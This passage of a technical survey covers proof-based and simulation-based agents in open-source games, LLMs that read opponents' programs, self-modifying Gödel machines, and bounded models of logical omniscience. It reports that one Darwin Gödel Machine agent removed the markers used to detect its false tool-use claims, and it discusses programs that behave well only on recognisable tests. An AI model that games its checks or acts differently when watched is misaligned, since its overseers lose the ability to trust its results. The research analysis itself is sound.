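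Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty is now choosing the right model and specification. In one case they discuss, an engineer at Anthropic had Claude formalize some of the company's code and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this a success at finding bugs, but it does not establish that the code is correct.

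In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the specification is simply that the opponent plays C. The programs are also mathematical objects, so the model of a program matches it exactly. An agent dealing with real software would need someone to define what counts as cooperation, and the proof would have to cover everything that could affect the other program's behavior.

### Two formalizations of proof-based agents

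Researchers have also used Lean to check theorems about proof-based agents. The two main efforts are A. M. Berns's *ModalAgents* (2026) and the formalization by Duclaux and colleagues. *ModalAgents* covers Barasz and colleagues' modal agents, whose choices depend on proofs of any length, so it has no proof budgets. It also has no evaluator that specifies how a program runs.

Duclaux and colleagues formalize agents with limited budgets, along with the theory S in which they search for proofs. Their evaluator defines which action each program plays against each opponent. Some programs simulate their opponents, and a chain of simulations might never end, so the evaluator takes a number called fuel, which limits how far it can go. A program plays an action if the evaluator returns that action for some amount of fuel, and adding more fuel never changes the action returned.

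When a program searches for a proof, the evaluator checks whether a proof of at most k symbols exists. It could do this by trying every string up to that length, but Duclaux and colleagues call this "computationally impractical", so they prove what the programs do instead of running them. Each result about a match gives the two actions and whether they hold for every k or only for all sufficiently large k.

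Duclaux and colleagues wrote some of these proofs by hand and used an AI agent for the others, with Lean checking the results. Levine describes this as an "automated pipeline" for writing proofs of cooperation. People designed the definitions, the theorem statements and the overall structure, while AI agents based on Claude wrote most of the code. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. About 96,000 of those lines prove that S can check its own proofs using limited resources, which the bounded version of Löb's theorem requires.

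Lean checks the proofs, so someone who wants to rely on the results does not have to read all of this code. But Lean cannot check whether the definitions describe the intended agents, so Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions that a reader has to check, including those of proof length and the evaluator. The formalization also relies on an existing Lean library for mathematical logic.

### Matches that remain undecided

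The formalization covers 12 programs, which gives 78 matches, including each program's match against itself. Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of them for large k. The other nine all involve FairBot_k or CIMCIC_k and depend on open questions about the length of proofs. CIMCIC_k cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.

One example is the match between FairBot_k and DBot, which simulates how its opponent would treat DefectBot and then does the opposite. FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with FairBot_k. But FairBot_k cooperates only if it can prove within k symbols that DBot will cooperate. To do so, it has to prove that its own proof search against DefectBot fails. Whether it can is an open question, the same one that arises for PrudentBot_k.

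The match between CupodBot_k and CIMCIC_k depends on two such questions. If CIMCIC_k finds the proof it needs, both programs cooperate. Otherwise CIMCIC_k defects. If CupodBot_k can prove this within its budget, it defects too; otherwise it cooperates and CIMCIC_k exploits it. Critch and colleagues had already narrowed the match to these three outcomes. The Lean result shows what each outcome depends on and links both questions to the open problem about the length of proofs of Con(n).

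The undecided matches made little difference in one experiment. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which higher-scoring programs became more common. Two matches between these programs were undecided. When the researchers assumed that the required proofs did not fit within the budget, all 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation. That number fell to 959 when they assumed the proofs did fit, and the other 41 populations were still at full defection when the simulation ended.

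### Proving an outcome and finding the agent's proof

The Lean results come from analysts outside the game, who can use any valid argument about the agents. An agent has to find a proof in its own theory and within its own budget, which can be much harder.

When FairBot_k plays CupodBot_k, analysts can prove that FairBot_k defects for every k, but CupodBot_k's search for a proof of this always fails. The analysts' proof relies on the fact that S proves only true statements, which S cannot prove about itself. S can still prove that FairBot_k defects by checking every string, but that proof is longer than k symbols.

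When two copies of FairBot_k play each other, the proof they need exists for large k, but the Lean formalization shows only that it exists, without constructing it. An engineer who wanted to supply the proof, so that FairBot_k only had to check it, would first have to construct it.

Modern AI provers might make FairBot practical. Suppose an agent gives an AI prover an hour to prove that the agent's opponent cooperates, and defects if the prover fails. Even if the prover is unreliable, no opponent can exploit the agent as long as the agent checks the proof before cooperating and its theory proves only truths.

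But the theorem about two FairBot_k agents does not show that two of these new agents would cooperate, because its proof relies on FairBot_k's search being exhaustive. To use the same argument for the new agents, we would have to prove that the AI prover finds a proof whenever a short enough one exists, and success on many other theorems does not establish this. The agents also cannot avoid the problem by tracing each other's search step by step. Such a proof would have to be longer than the search it describes, so each search would have to be longer than the other, which is impossible.

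The new agent might also defect against an opponent that FairBot_k would cooperate with, because the prover may fail to find a short proof in time.

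## Replacing proof with simulation or testing

An agent that can run its opponent's program can find out what the opponent will do without having to prove it. A system that rewrites itself can likewise test a change instead of proving that it helps. Researchers have built working programs of both kinds, but each lacks a guarantee that proof would have provided.

### A FairBot that runs its opponent

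Duclaux and colleagues point out that a completed simulation is a proof by direct calculation. The obvious design is therefore a program that runs its opponent and copies the result. But if both players submit this program, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, so neither stops.

Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, solved this problem in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, has two rules, where ε is a small probability:

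1. With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against the ε-grounded FairBot and copy the action it returns.

When two of these programs play each other, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain. The last run in the chain cooperates and all the earlier ones copy it, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

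If ε = 0.05, a chain has 1/ε = 20 runs on average. The probability that none of the first 100 runs ends the chain is 0.95^100, so only about 0.6% of chains are longer than that. Each player's program starts its own chain, so a match takes about 40 runs on average. Each run only draws a random number and perhaps calls another program, so a match is trivial for a computer. By contrast, nobody has calculated how large the proof budget must be for FairBot_k.

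The ε-grounded version loses FairBot's guarantee against exploitation because it cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time. With the payoffs used earlier, it averages 0.95 points in this match instead of 1, and DefectBot averages 1.1.

An opponent of the ε-grounded FairBot still scores more by always cooperating than by always defecting, as long as ε is below one half. Switching to defection gains the opponent one point from its own choice, but the chance that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates falls from 1 to ε, so the opponent loses 2(1 − ε) points. A smaller ε reduces the program's loss to defectors but makes the chains longer. At ε = 0.01, the program cooperates with DefectBot only 1% of the time but needs 100 runs on average.

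Unlike FairBot_k, the ε-grounded FairBot has no fixed limit on its running time. A chain of simulations between two ε-grounded FairBots ends with probability 1, but it can exceed any given time limit, and if the opponent's program runs forever, so does the simulation. One solution is to stop after 100 runs and defect, but two copies would then each defect by mistake in about 0.6% of matches.

In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan objects that the long back-and-forth is wasteful, because proving that two FairBots cooperate takes a fixed amount of computation, while the simulations take longer as ε shrinks. Oesterheld replies that a good compiler could recognize two ε-grounded FairBots and skip the simulations, since every possible chain ends in cooperation. This would also be a proof, but a very specific kind that needs no general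 search.

Like FairBot, the ε-grounded version cooperates with CooperateBot and misses the extra point it would get by defecting. Oesterheld is not sure that this is a mistake. Suppose the other player chooses at random from a list of programs. The first is CooperateBot, and each of the others cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with the previous program on the list. An agent that meets CooperateBot might then be inside a simulation run by the second program, which will defect if the agent does. This argument only matters if somebody designed the opponent strategically, and Filan points out that most things an agent meets are not agents.

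### Matches between provers and simulators

If one player submits FairBot and the other submits the ε-grounded FairBot, the two programs cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves this with Löb's theorem.

1. If PA proves that E cooperates with F, then F cooperates with E. This is how F works.
2. If F cooperates with E, then E cooperates with F, because E either cooperates outright or copies F.
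3. PA can prove both of these facts. It therefore proves "if it is provable that E cooperates with F, then E cooperates with F".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that E cooperates with F. F finds the proof and cooperates, and so does E.

To express E's random behavior in PA, Oesterheld treats the random bits as an extra input and considers two cases: either the bits make E cooperate outright, or they make it run F.

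CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, also cooperates with E. Step 2, with CIMCIC in place of F, is the sentence CIMCIC needs to prove, so this match does not require Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that provably defect against DefectBot, but E defects against DefectBot only with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld therefore adds a threshold θ to PrudentBot, which now requires its opponent to provably defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. This version cooperates with E if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, it cooperates with E if θ = 0.95 and defects if θ = 0.99.

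Oesterheld mostly sets aside limits on proof length. The four steps also work for FairBot_k if k is large enough, by the bounded version of Löb's theorem. But E would usually have to run FairBot_k, including its proof search, to find out what it does. So simulating an opponent takes little compute only if running the opponent's program does.

### Which outcomes simulation can support

A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player could do better by submitting a different program. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz proved that programs which compare source code can achieve, in equilibrium, any combination of average payoffs that players could produce by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could limit them to by punishing them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, one player could always cooperate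 while the other cooperates only 60% of the time. The first player would average 1.2 points, more than the 1 point from mutual defection.

Tennenholtz's equilibria are as fragile as cooperation between CliqueBots. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) investigated how many of these outcomes can be supported by programs that run each other, so that formatting doesn't matter.

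A single simulation can be too weak a test, as one of their examples shows. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then be fair and return $4, or be greedy and keep it all. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2 once and sends the money if the simulated player is fair. Player 2 can exploit this by being greedy a quarter of the time. The money then arrives with probability 0.75 and player 2 keeps $3 of it on average, so player 2 averages $2.25 overall, compared with $2 for always being fair. If player 1 simulates twice and requires a fair result both times, the money arrives with probability 0.56 and player 2's overall average falls to $1.69. With two simulations, player 2 can't earn more than $2 on average at any rate of greed.

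Games with three players are harder. If each program stops with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others, each run starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. With ε = 0.05 that is 1.9, so the number of simulations tends to grow exponentially, and the process has only about a 5% chance of ending.

Cooper and colleagues avoid this by letting the programs share a sequence of random numbers. A program uses the sequence to choose how many levels of simulation to run. It then removes some numbers from the start of the sequence before passing it to the programs it simulates, which ensures that they choose fewer levels. The programs now stop with probability 1 and can support essentially all of Tennenholtz's outcomes, except those where a player gets no more than the punishment payoff.

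The programs stop with probability 1, but they are still impractical. The number of simulations multiplies with each level, and when ε is small the average running time is infinite. Most of the simulations are duplicates, so if the programs store each result and reuse it, the average running time becomes polynomial in 1/ε.

Without shared random numbers, agents cannot reach some outcomes. Suppose three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can take 14 and leave the cooperators with nothing. Hiring a lawyer guarantees an equal split of 9 each, but only if at least two pirates hire one.

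Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, and bases this choice on a random number that stays the same in all the simulations another player runs. In each of the other two programs' simulations, pirate 1 either always defects or never does. But the two programs use different random numbers, so sometimes pirate 1 defects in only one program's simulations and only that program hires a lawyer, which achieves nothing. Pirate 1 averages 10.75 pieces if the others punish with lawyers and about 10.66 if they punish by defecting, both more than the 10 from cooperating. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition about halting, no programs that rely only on simulation can support full cooperation here.

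The Prisoner's Dilemma in this report does not have this problem, because each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on its own action and another that depends on the opponent's. In such games, simulation without shared random numbers works for every outcome that gives each player more than the punishment payoff.

### Language models that read and write the programs

Tournaments with real programs show how hard it is to analyze an opponent's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models are another substitute for proof, because they can read a program and predict what it will do.

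*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could predict the behavior of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, written in Python. A model had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84% when all the names in the code were replaced with meaningless strings, so the model did not depend much on recognizing a strategy's name. Models made more mistakes on strategies that act at random.

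An accuracy of 88% is low for an agent that has to decide whom to trust. If the errors were spread evenly, an agent relying on this model would misjudge about 12% of defectors, whereas the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with a defector in 5% of matches. The task was also easier than FairBot's, because the opponent in the question was fixed and did not read any code. Running each strategy for ten rounds was enough to find the correct answers.

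In a second experiment, agents based on the Kimi K2 model wrote programs to play against each other. In each of ten runs, two agents each wrote a new program ten times, and could read the opponent's previous program before each rewrite. Some agents had instructions to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where useful. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the exploitation of cooperative agents as moderate.

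They then calculated how a population would change if more successful types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could end up entirely cooperative or entirely deceptive, depending on its starting mix. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the pure payoff maximizers always took over.

These results provide little evidence about cooperation in a one-shot game, because each program played ten rounds and could use tit for tat without reading any code. The programs inspected their opponents' code much less after the first version.

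In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini read one player's program and write the best response to it, then revise its answer using error messages and scores. In three simple coordination games, the programs quickly reached the best possible outcome. In a harder game about gathering food, the scores were unstable and some programs failed to run. The players in all these games shared an interest in doing well, so the experiment did not test whether a model can spot an opponent that would exploit it.

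Glass replaces the programs with short English documents. One player, the dictator, either shares an endowment equally or takes all of it. A language model decides which by applying the dictator's document to the other player's. Claude Opus 4.6 decided all 81 pairings of nine documents. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of its decisions and Claude Fable 5 with 78. Under the highest-scoring document, Mirror, the dictator shares exactly when the other player would share if their roles were reversed. Under the lowest-scoring document, the dictator always takes everything.

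When Mirror plays itself, mutual sharing and mutual taking both fit the rule. Löb's theorem determines the outcome for FairBot, but here it depends on the language model, which produced mutual sharing. Glass calls this "a disposition of the arena" because the document does not guarantee it. A different model could produce mutual taking and still be following the document correctly.

Glass also considers it hopeless in practice to verify a program written by an adversary. The recent proofs about open-source libraries make this less clear, but nobody wrote those libraries to resist analysis. Similarly, the nine documents state their rules openly, so the high agreement between the language models judging them does not show how well the models would judge a document designed to mislead them.

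### Agents that act or change only on proof

Proof also takes a lot of computation for an agent that faces an unknown environment instead of another program. Marcus Hutter designed AIXItl as a computable version of AIXI, the ideal learner that considers every possible environment. AIXItl considers only programs that are at most l bits long and choose an action within t steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will get.

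1. Before it starts, AIXItl goes through all proofs up to a certain length. It keeps each program for which it finds a proof that the program never overstates its expected reward.
2. Whenever it has to act, it runs all the programs it kept.
3. It follows the program that promises the most.

The proofs are necessary because otherwise AIXItl could choose a program just because it predicts an enormous reward. Hutter proved that the reward AIXItl can justifiably predict is at least as high as that of any program within the length and time limits that has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its reward.

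Choosing one action takes time proportional to t × 2^l, in addition to the initial search for proofs, which takes time exponential in the allowed proof length. Suppose l is only 100 bits, enough for about twelve characters of text, and each program may run for one second. Running 2^100 programs one after another would take about 10^30 seconds, roughly three trillion times the age of the universe.

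Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, uses proof to decide when to change its own code. It starts with ordinary software for acting in its environment and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its code, its environment and the quantity it should maximize, called its utility. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the change now leads to higher expected utility than continuing to search.

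Schmidhuber argues that every such change is globally optimal. Before making a change, the machine must prove that making it now is better than continuing to search, which might lead to an even better change. The machine therefore cannot get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one.

This is a strong guarantee, but it holds only if the axioms are accurate, and nobody has an accurate set of axioms for the real world. It also does not cover how soon the machine will find a provable improvement, or whether it ever will. Until it finds one, the machine runs its original software. The Löbian obstacle from the first section makes it especially hard to prove that the most interesting changes, such as switching to a more capable successor, are safe.

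### Testing the changes instead

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) keeps the idea of a program that rewrites itself but drops the requirement to prove that each change will help, which the paper calls "impractical." Instead, the machine tests each new version on programming tasks. It starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that lets it edit files and use other tools.

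1. It picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. The agent modifies its own code to create a new version.
3. The new version attempts the programming tasks.
4. If it still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the machine discards it.

The archive also keeps weaker agents, because a version that scores badly may lead to a better one later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the improvement came from the code around it.

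An unlimited search for proofs might never have found any of these changes. To prove that one of them helps, the machine would need axioms about how a language model responds to new instructions and which tasks it will face. The tests don't need such axioms, but they show only that an agent did well on particular tasks. Scores also vary by chance. On a test with 200 tasks, an agent that solves half of them on average will often score three or four percentage points higher or lower.

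A change can also raise the score without improving the agent. In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers wanted agents to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' code used to detect these false claims. A Gödel machine could exploit a badly defined utility in the same way, but a proof about the intended goal would have ruled out this change.

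Several later systems also rely on tests. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the performance of its descendants as well as its own. This is closer to Schmidhuber's original criterion, which takes into account all the later changes a rewrite makes possible. Live-SWE-Agent improves its own tools while working on a task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) evolves coding agents by comparing them.

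A test shows more about a program the more closely it matches the situation in which the program will later run. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a program can behave well on every test input and badly on all others, so tests deter bad behavior only if the program cannot distinguish them from real use. The ε-grounded FairBot meets this condition because it gives its simulated opponent exactly the input that the opponent gets in the real game. The benchmark tasks used to test a self-improving coding agent do not meet it, because they can differ recognizably from the agent's later work.

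## Weakening perfect deduction until it can be computed

An agent can learn what a program does by simulating or testing it, but it also has beliefs about other things, and the standard model of those beliefs assumes perfect deduction. In this model, every sentence is either true or false in each possible world. An agent knows φ, written Kφ, if φ is true in every world it considers possible. Suppose someone draws a card from an ordinary deck and tells the agent that it is red. The agent then considers 26 worlds possible, one for each red card. It knows that the card is a heart or a diamond, because this is true in all 26, but it doesn't know which.

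An agent of this kind is logically omniscient, for two reasons:

1. If φ and "if φ then ψ" are both true in every world the agent considers possible, then so is ψ. The agent therefore knows every consequence of what it knows.
2. A tautology is true in every world, so the agent knows every tautology, however long.

Jaakko Hintikka noticed and named the problem of logical omniscience in 1962, according to *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*. Halpern and Pucella point out in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that omniscience is harmless in some applications but not in others. For example, some encryption is secure only because adversaries cannot factor large numbers, but an omniscient adversary who knows a number also knows its prime factors.

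### What omniscience costs

In propositional logic, a conclusion follows from some premises unless there is a counterexample, an assignment of true or false to each letter that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. With 100 letters, there are 2^100 assignments to rule out. A program can quickly check any one counterexample, so deciding whether a conclusion follows is in co-NP, the class of problems where a "no" answer has evidence that is easy to check. It is co-NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class. D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay (2013), in *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics*, note that propositional logic is tractable only if P = NP.

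Modal logic adds sentences about knowledge. With one agent, the problem stays co-NP-complete in the standard logics, because a counterexample needs at most a few worlds for each K in the formula. With two or more agents, who may reason about each other's knowledge, a counterexample can need exponentially many worlds. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses showed in 1992 that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, like deciding formulas of GL.

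In first-order logic, which has quantifiers, no algorithm can decide whether a conclusion follows from given premises. An agent that knew every consequence of Peano arithmetic could solve the halting problem.

### Explicit and implicit belief

The simplest way to avoid omniscience is to give the agent a list of sentences and stipulate that it believes those and no others. Aaronson calls this solution vacuous because it doesn't explain how or why the agent knows anything on the list.

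In 1984, Hector Levesque proposed a logic with two kinds of belief. Implicit belief uses ordinary possible worlds and is closed under deduction. Explicit belief uses "situations", in which a sentence can be true, false, neither, or both. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if it is true in every situation the agent considers.

This removes both kinds of omniscience. "p or not p" is not true in a situation that has no information about p, so the agent need not explicitly believe it. Suppose the agent explicitly believes "p or q" and "not p". In some of its situations, p may be both true and false while q has no value. Both beliefs are true there but q is not, so the agent need not explicitly believe q.

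Explicit belief is easy to compute if all the agent's beliefs are clauses, which are letters and negated letters joined by "or". The agent then explicitly believes a clause exactly when it contains every letter and negated letter of some clause on the agent's list. For arbitrary formulas, the test is as hard as in classical logic, because the system it uses, First-Degree Entailment (FDE), is also co-NP-complete, according to D'Agostino and Solares-Rojas in *Tractable depth-bounded approximations to FDE*.

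With Levesque's repair, the agent misses very easy conclusions. It may believe that its keys are in the drawer or the coat, and that they are not in the drawer, without believing that they are in the coat. In other respects, its beliefs are still closed under deduction. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) points out that an agent in this logic who explicitly believes two sentences also explicitly believes their conjunction.

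### Awareness

In 1988, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern instead kept the possible worlds and gave the agent an awareness set, a list of the sentences it can use in its reasoning. The agent explicitly knows φ if φ is in its awareness set and true in every world it considers possible. *Logic of Awareness in Agent's Reasoning* (2023) describes this as the main approach in logics of awareness.

The awareness set can contain any sentences, so the model can represent almost any pattern of knowledge. An agent might know "p and q" but not p, because only the conjunction is in its set. Halpern and Pucella discuss a theorem that, for every finite list of sentences, there is an awareness model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences. In the proof, the agent considers no worlds possible, so every sentence is trivially true in all of them and the awareness set alone determines what the agent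 knows. If the agent has to consider at least one world possible, the sentences it knows must be consistent with each other.

This flexibility means the model predicts very little until someone specifies the awareness set. One natural rule is that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of every letter in it. This works well for an agent that has never heard of some concept. But an agent that is aware of 100 letters is omniscient about every sentence built from them, so the rule does not represent limited computation.

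Awareness does not make knowledge easier to compute either. To find out whether it explicitly knows a sentence, the agent must still check whether the sentence is true in every world it considers possible, which is as hard as before, and it must also check its awareness set.

Halpern and Pucella also describe algorithmic knowledge, in which an agent knows φ if its own algorithm outputs "yes" when given φ. The algorithm can be as fast as we like, but the definition does not specify which algorithm a reasonable agent should have. Depth-bounded logics fill this gap for propositional logic.

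### Counting hypothetical steps

*An Informational View of Classical Logic* (D'Agostino, 2015) separates inferences that use only information the agent has, called actual information, from those that require the agent to suppose something it doesn't know, called virtual information. LUCI's *Logic and Bounded Rationality. Classical Propositional Logic* illustrates the difference with Sudoku. In an easy step, the numbers already on the grid rule out all but one number for a cell. In a harder step, the player has to try each remaining possibility for one cell and notice that they all lead to the same number in another cell.

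At depth 0, the agent uses only simple rules that don't require suppositions. For example, it can infer B from "A or B" and "not A", "not B" from "not both A and B" and A, and "A or B" from A. The first example needs just one of these rules:

1. "p or q" is a premise.
2. "not p" is a premise.
3. So q.

A depth-0 argument can be long. One of D'Agostino's examples starts from "if p or q, then not r", "if p and t, then r", and p. The agent infers "p or q", then "not r", then "not both p and t", and finally "not t".

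The second example has the premises "p or q" and "p or not q". Here p follows in classical logic, but not at depth 0, since the agent would need to know whether q is true before it could use either premise to reach p. At depth 1, it can suppose each answer in turn:

1. Suppose q. Then "not q" is false, so p follows from "p or not q".
2. Suppose not q. Then p follows from "p or q".
3. Both cases lead to p, and one of them must hold. So p.

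In general, a conclusion follows from the premises at depth k + 1 if, for some sentence A, it follows at depth k both from the premises with A added and from the premises with "not A" added.

People often miss conclusions that need such a step. Baldi and Hosni (2022), in *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability*, discuss a puzzle by Levesque. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80% of people get this wrong, and most of them answer that it cannot be determined. The puzzle has depth 1, and its answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is not, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her.

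### What each depth costs

If n is the number of symbols in the premises and conclusion, a program can decide whether the conclusion follows at depth 0 in time proportional to n². At depth 1, it can try supposing each part of the premises and conclusion. This gives about n choices with two depth-0 problems each, so the time grows as n³. D'Agostino's bound for depth k is n^(k+2).

Every fixed depth is therefore tractable, but the running time rises quickly with depth. Suppose n = 1,000, the number of steps equals the bound, and a computer performs a billion steps per second. Depth 0 takes a thousandth of a second, depth 1 a second, depth 2 about 17 minutes, depth 3 nearly 12 days, and depth 4 about 32 years.

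Every valid inference of classical propositional logic can be made at some depth. Depth m is always enough for an inference containing m letters, because an agent can suppose a value for each letter, nesting each supposition inside the last, and then calculate the value of every sentence as in a truth table. If some fixed depth were enough for every inference, propositional logic would be tractable and P would equal NP.

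| Model | q from "p or q" and "not p" | p from "p or q" and "p or not q" | Cost of deciding what the agent believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds | Yes | Yes | co-NP-complete |
| Levesque's explicit belief | No | No | Polynomial for clauses; co-NP-complete in general |
| Awareness | If aware of q | If aware of p | As for possible worlds |
| Depth 0 | Yes | No | About n² steps |
| Depth 1 | Yes | Yes | About n³ steps |

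A limited depth also makes hidden contradictions less harmful. In classical logic, everything follows from contradictory premises. Suppose an agent believes "p or q", "p or not q", "not p or q" and "not p or not q". These four sentences cannot all be true, but no contradiction follows from them at depth 0, so the agent does not come to believe everything. At depth 1 it supposes p, then "not p", and finds a contradiction in both cases. D'Agostino points out that an agent can find any contradictions at depth 0 in quadratic time, and stop drawing conclusions until it has removed them.

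The limit also has the odd consequence that an agent may believe a lemma, and be able to infer something from it, without believing the result. If the agent infers the lemma at depth 1 and then uses it in another depth-1 argument, the combined argument may have depth 2. *M. D'Agostino, S. Modgil and C. Larese. Depth-Bounded Reasoning. Volume I* (Solares-Rojas, 2025) describes two versions of the logic. Unlike the weak version, the strong version counts only suppositions nested inside each other, so several separate depth-1 arguments in a row still have depth 1.

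Baldi and Hosni use the same hierarchy to approximate probabilities. Suppose an agent knows only that two thirds of the balls in an urn are yellow or green. At depth 0, it assigns belief 2/3 to "yellow or green" and 0 to each color alone. By supposing "yellow" and then "not yellow", it can divide the 2/3 between the colors. Under suitable conditions, its beliefs approach ordinary probabilities as the depth grows.

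None of this makes FairBot computable, because proofs in PA require quantifiers. *Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-order Logic* (D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil, 2025) outlines a similar hierarchy for first-order logic. But if every level were decidable and the levels together recovered all of first-order logic, no algorithm could, for every inference, either find the level it needs or determine that no level is enough.

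*Depth-bounded epistemic logic* (2023) instead limits how many times "knows that" can be nested. It applies this limit to a puzzle in which children can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own, and have to work out whether they are muddy from what the others don't say. The paper gives upper and lower bounds on the depth of reasoning the children need.

### Complexity as a measure of knowledge

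Aaronson argues that complexity theory can explain part of what we mean by knowledge, using an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers contain the same information. If knowledge is a set of facts, it is unclear whether these people know the factors.

Aaronson suggests that knowing how to do something is more basic than knowing that something is true. On this view, someone knows the answer to a question if they have an efficient method for answering a family of similar questions and recognize that the question belongs to that family. For example, schools teach a fast method for multiplication, but nobody has published a fast method for factoring large numbers on an ordinary computer.

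An agent's abilities can be closed under natural rules without making it omniscient. If it can efficiently compute f and g, it can also efficiently compute f(g(x)), but combining functions in such ways need not let it compute everything. In 1965, Alan Cobham started with simple functions such as addition and multiplication, and allowed a few ways of combining them, including a restricted form of repetition. He showed that this produces exactly the functions that a machine can compute in polynomial time. Exponentiation is excluded, for example, because its result can have exponentially many digits.

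One of three objections Aaronson considers to his proposal is that an agent who already has every polynomial-time ability could never learn a new algorithm. He replies that people can have an ability without knowing it, or know an algorithm without knowing what it computes. This reply requires a further account of how people know about algorithms, but the proposal already explains why people can't factor large numbers.

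It is also unclear which family a question belongs to. "Is 432,150 composite?" is an instance of a hard problem about large numbers, but also of a trivial problem about large numbers that end in 0. Aaronson's criterion is whether the person notices the last digit. This seems right, but it means complexity theory alone can't determine what someone knows.

The remaining objection is that complexity theory describes how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, so it may not explain why a single question is hard. It explains why nobody plays perfect chess on boards of every size, since the time required grows exponentially. But perfect play on an ordinary board takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10^60, and any fixed number counts as polynomial. Aaronson replies that results about growth are usually a good guide to practical cases, and should be accepted as explanations until someone shows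 otherwise. He still concludes that complexity theory has "not yet come close" to solving the problem of omniscience.

### Is every cut-off arbitrary?

Any limit on deduction raises the question of why it is set there and not somewhere else. Our ordinary idea of knowledge has no sharp boundary. Aaronson gives the example of 83,190, which most people have never thought about but would immediately recognize as composite. Many people have seen that 91 is composite but still need a moment to remember it.

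Aaronson defends polynomial time on the grounds that very different definitions lead to it. Cobham's definition, for example, doesn't mention machines or running times. One of his starting functions seems chosen to produce polynomial growth, but Daniel Leivant and others later found purely logical definitions of the same class that avoid this. This shows that polynomial time is a natural category, but it doesn't help with a single question such as chess on an ordinary board.

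Depth does apply to single questions, which D'Agostino considers an advantage over accounts based on complexity. He defines depth by the suppositions an inference needs, and tractability is only a consequence. Depth 0 is a natural limit because all deeper inferences need suppositions. Choosing between depth 2 and depth 3 has no such justification, but needs none if the limit k represents a particular agent's resources, as a proof budget does.

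The depth of an inference depends partly on which formulas the modeler lets the agent suppose, and this choice is harder to defend. For example, "(p and q) or not (p and q)" has depth 1 if the agent may suppose "p and q" as a whole, but depth 2 if it may suppose only single letters. The choice matters little when a result holds for every sufficiently high limit, as cooperation between two FairBot_k agents does. But if a result holds at depth 2 and fails at depth 3, we need independent evidence about how the agent reasons.

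### Why an agent cannot prove that its proofs are right

Two reasons to weaken a perfect reasoner are the amount of computation it needs and the Löbian obstacle from the first section. An agent that reasons in PA can prove □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it can already prove, so it cannot in general approve its own proofs or those of an equally strong successor. The same is true of every consistent theory that extends PA.

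A successor with a stronger theory is no easier to trust. Suppose the parent uses PA and the successor uses a theory T that contains all the axioms of PA.

1. PA proves that any proof in PA is also a proof in T.
2. Suppose PA also proved "if T proves φ, then φ" for every φ.
3. PA would then prove "if PA proves φ, then φ" for every φ.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA would prove every sentence, including false ones.

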